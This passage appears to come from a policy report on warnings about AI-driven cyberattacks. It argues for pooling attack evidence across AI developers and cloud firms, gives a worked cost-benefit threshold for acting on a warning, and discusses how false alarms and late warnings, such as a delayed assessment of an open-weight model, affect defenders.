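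Governments are well placed to combine evidence from companies that each see only part of an attack. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes a public exchange where AI developers, cloud companies and others would pool signs of attacks by AI agents. The exchange would be particularly useful for attacks that use open-weight models, because a security firm may have the malware while a cloud company has the payment records, and neither could identify the attacker alone.

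### False alarms and missed warnings

A warning is worth acting on if the expected reduction in harm is greater than the cost of acting. Suppose an organisation would lose L dollars in an attack, and a precaution costs C dollars and cuts the chance of that attack by a fraction r. The precaution is worthwhile if the chance of attack is greater than:

C ÷ (r × L)

This hypothetical company would lose $2 million in a successful attack.

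| Precaution | Cost | Reduction in chance of attack | Worthwhile if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| List all internet-facing systems | $2,000 | 10% | 1% |
| Install urgent fixes over a weekend | $40,000 | 40% | 5% |
| Take a sales system offline for a month | $400,000 | 80% | 25% |

If the warning implies a 7% chance of attack over the coming months, the company should make the list and install the fixes but keep the sales system running. A warning that only told readers to "take immediate action" would be less useful, because some would spend too much and others would ignore it.

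False alarms also make people less likely to respond to later warnings. If 80% of recipients act on a warning today but only 40% would act after several false alarms, the next real warning will prevent half as much harm. PromptLock, a university prototype, could have had this effect if companies had spent money defending against it. Analysts can reduce the risk by stating how they know that attackers have used a sample, or by stating that they don't know whether attackers have used it.

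It is hard to tell afterwards whether a warning was a false alarm. World leaders, including Japan's prime minister, urged people to install the fix for php2shell. Some security professionals called the danger overhyped because there was no mass exploitation. Hacktron disagrees because the flaw is real and Hacktron's tests show that the best models can exploit it. Some attacks may have failed because people heeded the warning and installed the fix. To judge the warning fairly, an analyst would have to estimate what would have happened without it.

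Missed warnings are harder to count, since most victims never learn that someone had relevant test results. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 nine days before publishing it, and defenders could have used those days. For open-weight models, the harm from a late warning can also keep growing, because attackers can use the model for years. This is a good reason to publish early when the suggested precautions are easy to take, but to wait for firmer evidence before asking anyone to shut down a system they depend on.
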